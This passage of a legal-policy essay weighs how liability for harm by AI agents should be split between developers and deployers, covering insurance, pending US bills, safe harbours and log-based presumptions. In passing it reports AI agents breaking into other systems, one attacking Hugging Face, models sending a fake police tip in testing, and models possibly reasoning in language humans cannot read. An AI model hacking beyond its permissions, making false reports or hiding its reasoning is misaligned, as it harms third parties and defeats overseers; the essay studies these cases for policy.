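The proposal is weakest on that compensation. The paper favours limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what it had put into the A-corp, and the paper proposes no minimum contribution. The wholesaler could give its A-corp $5,000, have it run the purchasing agent, and withdraw the profits every month. After the break-in, the rival would collect $5,000 or less. The agents would also have little to lose, which undermines the reason for giving them assets.

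The paper responds that courts can "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the separate company and making its owner pay. Courts may do this when the owner gave the company too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it for fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongful act, or negligently created the harmful system, would be liable even if the court did not pierce the veil. The paper calls for courts to develop these rules aggressively for A-corps, and it accepts unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it.

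Case law gives this answer only modest support. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which the paper cites, a New York businessman had divided his taxis among ten companies with two cabs each. Each cab carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. After one of them badly injured a pedestrian, New York's highest court held that thin funding and minimal insurance did not by themselves make the owner personally liable.

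The paper also cites Robert Thompson's 1991 study of reported American decisions, which found that courts pierced the veil in about 31% of tort cases and about 42% of contract cases. The reverse might seem fairer, since a seller can ask about a company's finances before shipping the goods and a pedestrian can't. Judges would have to become much stricter to protect the rival, and even then piercing the veil wouldn't help if the owner were a consultant with no savings.

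### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require deployers to insure their agents, much as most countries require drivers to insure their cars. A deployer with only $100,000 had no reason to buy constraint under strict liability. If it must carry $1,000,000 of cover, and the premium is $100,000 without constraint and $20,000 with it, it will buy the constraint. Insurance also ensures that the rival gets paid, whereas an A-corp with $5,000 achieves neither result.

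The two ideas would work together, because a registry could refuse to list an A-corp without proof of insurance. That requirement would set the minimum funding in advance, and victims would not have to ask a court to pierce the corporate veil.

Britain already has a rule of this type for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the owner failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer must still compensate an injured stranger, but the policy may let it recover the money from the owner, which preserves the owner's incentive to install updates.

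Cars are easier to insure than agents because they have number plates and insurers can price cover from a century of accident records. A law requiring insurance for agents would have to define which software needs cover, which is difficult because the same model can write a poem or empty a bank account, depending on its permissions. It would also depend on insurers being willing to sell. If it took effect while they were still adding exclusions, small firms might be unable to buy cover at a reasonable price, which would effectively ban them from using agents.

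Legislators could make cover easier to find by setting a low minimum, but that would repeat the problem in *Walkovszky*. If compulsory cover were $100,000 and the wholesaler had no other assets, the rival would still lose $900,000.

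## Proposed rules for splitting liability between developer and deployer

Under many developers' contracts, the deployer can bear most of the loss even when the developer was more to blame. Legislators can override those contracts, and several American proposals from 2025 and 2026 would settle in advance which company pays. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### The White House's preference for lawsuits

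The Trump administration argues that existing liability law will keep AI safer than new rules would. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Trump also wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

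A respectable economic argument supports this position. A developer usually knows more about its model's faults than a regulator does, and damages can cover harms that nobody thought to write a rule about. Shavell compared liability with regulation in 1984 and counted better knowledge as a reason to rely on lawsuits. But he also saw reason to regulate because some injurers can't pay for the harm they cause and others never get sued. Both problems affect deployers of AI agents, so the administration's argument works better for large developers than for the small firms that rent their agents.

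It also assumes that victims have a claim they can win. Eastland found few precedents on who is liable for a rogue agent or how careful a company has to be. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Ten days earlier, AI executives had signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Neither document gives the rival in case B grounds to sue.

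### Four proposals side by side

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who disagrees with the White House about the need for legislation, is behind two of the four main proposals. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy are behind the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals with hacking. He and the Democrat Dick Durbin sponsor the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which would apply product liability to AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers pay for harm their agents cause. The fourth proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill for legislators to adopt. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

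| Proposal | Who pays | For what harm | Fault and defences | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Deployer and developer | Hacking | Deployer liable if reckless; developer liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards | Announced 1 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; deployer in limited cases | Injury, property damage, financial loss and some other harms | Negligence, broken warranty, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Introduced September 2025 |
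| CLAIM Act | Developer | Harm caused by its agents | Reasonable care is no defence | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophe | Strict liability; the AI's autonomy is no defence | Model text, July 2026 |

Bills still pending when the next Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

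### A hacking law that covers agents

On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But he also warned that hacking laws might not apply because they require proof of intent.

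LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue both developers and deployers under the federal hacking law. He also wanted strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries. The rival in case B lost only data, so it could use the first proposal but not the second.

Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly worried about China. Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating to avoid falling behind, and Rick Scott made a similar point. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, thought voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation to attend. The company said it was working with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

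Hawley and Murphy announced their bill the next day. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to holding "operators and developers" liable. In this bill, an operator is the same as a deployer. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, but the senators' release uses only the word "announced".

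葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, explains that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create civil and criminal liability. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

The test for deployers is less clear. Roll Call describes it as reckless deployment, which normally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. 葉 describes it as requiring the deployer to know that its agent will recklessly cause damage, which is much harder to prove. Suppose the wholesaler in case B read a warning that its agent might break into other systems, but still gave it unrestricted internet access. The wholesaler is probably liable under Roll Call's version, but perhaps not under 葉's.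 If nobody at the wholesaler read the warning, it was only careless and would not be liable under either.

Like the existing hacking law, the bill would therefore give deployers an incentive not to read safety reports, except where negligence law holds them liable for their ignorance.

The rival has a better claim against the developer. By late 2026 no large developer could easily deny that its agents can hack. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that only the company responsible for the first such incident could say it did not know. This argument is doubtful under current law but would be enough under the bill, where the dispute would be about safeguards. If the developer shipped a purchasing agent with unrestricted access switched on, the rival should win. If the developer's safeguards were reasonable and the wholesaler wasn't reckless, the rival recovers nothing.

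Not everyone thinks the hacking law is the right place for this. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that a change might not help because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. A further problem is that the bill would attach criminal penalties to what a developer merely should have known. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Criminal law rarely punishes carelessness about property, and courts might interpret the safeguards requirement narrowly to avoid doing so here. (Before the hearing, Hawley spoke of "reckless" design by developers. If the final text returns to that word, much of the rival's advantage disappears.)

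The bill covers only hacking. It would not cover the $50,000 order in case A, an agent that leaks files it had permission to read, or the fake tip that Anthropic's models sent to the police during testing.

### Product liability by statute

The AI LEAD Act is the most detailed of the four. Its sponsors were thinking mainly about children and chatbots, judging by *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2025), which compares AI to a defective toy car. But the bill covers almost any software that makes decisions or predictions.

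The proposal would remove several obstacles that the rival faces under current American product law. It would treat an AI system as a product and count financial injury as a harm alongside property damage, so the economic loss rule would no longer matter and nobody would have to decide whether data is property. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", which makes it hard for a developer to argue that a surprising break-in had nothing to do with the design. The rival would normally still have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as one that limited the agent to approved websites, but not if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable".

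However, the rival might not be able to sue. The bill's main sections are headed "harm to business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies. But section 301, which creates the right to sue, lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The bill elsewhere distinguishes individuals from corporations, and the US Supreme Court held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. An attorney general could bring the case, but the bill refers to compensation "on behalf of individuals". Leaving out companies looks like a drafting mistake. If Congress didn't correct it, the rival would have to rely on state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

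The wholesaler would be liable for the agent in three situations. The first is a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose and that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. The second is intentional misuse. The third is when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, in which case the wholesaler would pay in its place and could try to recover the money later.

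Switching on a permission that the developer offers is neither a modification nor a misuse. The careless wholesaler that gave its agent unrestricted access would therefore owe nothing under the bill, and the court would have to dismiss it from the case on request if a solvent developer was available to pay. The bill would therefore do little to make deployers constrain their agents. The Trump America AI Act, a March 2026 discussion draft, would do more because it puts a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on deployers as well as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

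The stand-in rule does give deployers one good incentive, which is to avoid developers who can't be made to pay for defects. Suppose the wholesaler can save $5,000 a year by renting its agent from a foreign company with no American assets. If defects in that agent are expected to cause $20,000 of harm a year, the saving is no longer worthwhile, because the wholesaler would be liable for that harm. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to sue them but not to collect damages.

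Developers also could not use contracts to limit their liability "unreasonably", which would threaten the caps based on a year's fees. Where both companies contributed to the harm, each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion" it caused. That wording is hard to interpret because joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss. If the developer caused $600,000 of the rival's loss and the wholesaler cannot pay its $400,000, it is unclear whether the developer or the rival would bear the shortfall.

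National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) points out that the bill defines defects by the product's condition at the time of sale, although AI systems can change afterwards. This is a serious problem when a customer rents an agent by the month and the developer updates it every few weeks. The EU directive avoids this problem by keeping the developer responsible for as long as the developer controls the updates. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it was passed, which raises questions of fairness. Bexis (2025) notes that the bill contains no separate claim for manufacturing defects, though an agent that departs from its intended design might still be in a "defective condition".

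### Making careful developers pay

Trahan released her draft on 7 October 2026. Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

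This matters most in the hardest version of case B, where the wholesaler was careful and nobody knew about the flaw. The Hawley-Murphy bill, like negligence and product liability law, would probably leave the rival with the $1,000,000 loss, while a rule like Trahan's would make the developer pay it.

The drawback, as in the numerical model, is that the wholesaler has less reason to be careful unless the developer's prices or contract provide one. If a business only wants to buy stock, for example, the developer could refuse to supply it with an agent that has a command line. The developer could also demand an indemnity, so a final bill should specify which indemnities are allowed.

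The Future of Life Institute's model bill exempts deployers and voids any contract that forces someone else to indemnify the developer. It covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only catastrophes, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The institute compares developing such models to blasting or storing explosives, for which courts have long imposed strict liability.

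The harm in Case B is a thousandth of the bill's $1 billion threshold. But the bill also counts total harm over any 12 months, so a thousand such break-ins by the same model in a year would meet the threshold, if lost data counts as property damage. The rival might then have a claim that it did not have when it lost its data. A developer whose model caused $900 million of damage would owe nothing under the bill, although negligence and product liability law would still apply.

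In a companion proposal on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) objects that developers push liability onto deployers who have little ability to test or fix the model. The objection is fair when the fix requires retraining the model. It is a much weaker reason to exempt a deployer that gave its agent every password in the company, because the deployer could have quickly restricted that access.

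Contract disputes are the largest gap in all four proposals. None is designed to settle whether the seller in case A can hold the wholesaler to the order. S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, would let users appoint an AI agent as their representative on online platforms, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observes that even this bill does not address when the agent can legally bind the user.

### The industry's case against strict liability

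Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that bills like the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the wider economy. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework that would instead protect developers when a third party misuses their tools and avoid open-ended liability. There are some good arguments for the objection to such bills, though it sounds like self-interest when stated this briefly.

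One argument for holding the deployer liable is that the deployer controls how the model is used. The same model can summarise a report or run a company's purchasing, and its developer may not know which. Similarly, a steelmaker isn't liable for every badly designed bridge. The comparison fails when the harm comes from the model's own tendencies, such as working around barriers, because every customer gets those. It is much stronger when the deployer gave the agent the dangerous permission.

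Another argument against making developers pay for all the harm their models cause is that developers collect only part of the value those models create. Suppose a model brings its users $100 million a year in benefits, causes $30 million of harm and earns its developer $20 million. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million a year and might withdraw the model, although society is $70 million better off with it. The usual answer is that the developer could raise its prices, since users who gain $100 million should be willing to pay more than $20 million. A developer that gives its model away cannot do this, so the argument is strongest for models that anyone can download free. The institute's bill would make the developers of those models liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

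The argument about China is less persuasive as it stands, because a liability rule would also apply to a Chinese company's American sales. But damages would be hard to collect, and if only developers are liable, deployers may switch to models from companies that no American court can reach. A rule that holds the deployer liable in place of an absent developer, like the one in the AI LEAD Act, removes much of those companies' advantage.

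Strict liability could also bankrupt a developer if one bad update caused thousands of break-ins in a week. Capping total liability and requiring insurance up to the cap would limit that risk. Once claims reached the cap, the remaining victims would go unpaid, as they would if the developer went bankrupt.

### A safe harbour for deployers

The four proposals mostly try to influence deployers by deciding who pays. Legislators could also directly reward companies for constraining their agents, for example through a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard.

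The RISE Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would make a developer immune from liability when a learned professional, such as a doctor, uses the developer's product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, the developer would have to publish the product's known limitations and failure modes and keep that information current. Reckless developers would get no protection.

A safe harbour for deployers needs its own standard. In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a House bill that would create security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had already published something close to a checklist in January 2026, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is voluntary and gives nobody immunity, but it shows what such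 a standard could contain.

Under the Singapore framework, organisations should assess the risks before they deploy an agent, including whether its actions can be reversed. They should then limit the tools and data it can reach and give it its own identity, so that they can trace what it does. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible steps, and the organisation should check that this approval works, because reviewers tend to trust a system that has usually been right. The framework also recommends testing before launch, a gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards.

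If the wholesaler had taken all these precautions, its agent would probably have had no way into the rival's system. The main benefit of making them a safe harbour is that the wholesaler would know in advance what would be enough. Under ordinary negligence law, it has to guess whether a court will expect it to spend $20,000 or $70,000 on constraining the agent.

But a general standard still leaves much to guesswork. "Limit the agent's tools" leaves unclear whether a purchasing agent may have a command line. A precise rule would settle that but could be out of date within months. A rule that agents must run in an isolated environment might have looked strict enough in January 2026, but in July OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face. Whoever writes the standard would have to revise it at least yearly, and protection should depend on meeting the current version.

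The other danger is that deployers comply only on paper. Suppose a consultant will produce the required risk assessment and policies for $3,000, and no one checks the agent's permissions. The wholesaler buys the documents and leaves the agent unconstrained. The total cost to society is then $103,000, slightly worse than with no rule. Inspecting the agent's actual settings would help more than inspecting the documents.

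Even if a wholesaler honestly complies with the conditions of a safe harbour, the rival goes uncompensated when the wholesaler's agent breaks into its systems. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting the wholesaler only from penalties and punitive damages, so that it still has to pay for the loss. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court may consider a developer's compliance with safety rules, but compliance does not rule out a finding that the product was defective.

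### A presumption that logs can rebut

A second approach changes who has to prove carelessness. Once the rival showed that the wholesaler's agent caused the damage, the court would presume the wholesaler was at fault. The wholesaler could rebut the presumption with logs showing what permissions the agent had, who approved its risky steps and how the automatic stop worked.

Suppose, using the case B figures, that without a presumption of carelessness the rival could prove carelessness only 15% of the time. A wholesaler that left its agent unconstrained would then expect to pay $15,000 a year, which is less than the $20,000 cost of moderate constraint, so it would not constrain the agent. With the presumption, it would expect to pay the full $100,000, because it would have no records of precautions to offer in its defense.

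The result depends on what counts as an adequate log. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, wanted developers to preserve a human-readable record of their models' reasoning. He also warned, according to 葉, that within 12 months models might develop a language humans cannot understand. If they did, a legal standard that relies on readable reasoning could become useless soon after it took effect. Records of commands, permissions and approvals should remain useful for longer.

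Deployers could also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. A company might hand over fifty million log entries and leave the rival to find the important one, or show that a manager approved every step without showing that the manager read any of them. Courts could address the first problem by requiring a usable summary backed by the full record. The second is harder to address, though approvals that took half a second each would suggest that the manager hadn't read the steps.

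In case B, a careful wholesaler with good logs would still owe nothing, and so would a careless one that the rival never traced.

### Stricter liability for irreversible actions

A third rule would make the deployer strictly liable when its agent does something that cannot be undone, and liable only for carelessness otherwise. Strict liability would apply to deleting a database but not to putting the wrong item in a shopping basket.

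This rule is attractive because it would encourage deployers to concentrate on the few steps where mistakes do the most damage and to choose suppliers that make actions reversible. A deployer might pay extra for a host that delays every deletion, as Railway's website did, because being able to cancel a deletion would reduce its liability.

Legislators would have to define "irreversible". If the test were whether the data was eventually recovered, as PocketOS's was, the deployer's standard of liability would depend on somebody else's backups. A better test would be whether the deployer could undo the action by itself. In case B the wholesaler could not, because the data was in the rival's system, so it would owe the $1,000,000 however careful it had been.

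That definition also covers every email and payment, so the rule would need a minimum level of harm to exclude ordinary mistakes. The rule should not excuse the deployer merely because a human approved the step, since companies could then avoid liability by hiring someone to approve everything. An agent can also reach an irreversible result through steps that each look harmless, such as moving files into a temporary folder that is emptied overnight. A court would have to look at the whole sequence, including whether the agent should have detected that the folder is emptied automatically.
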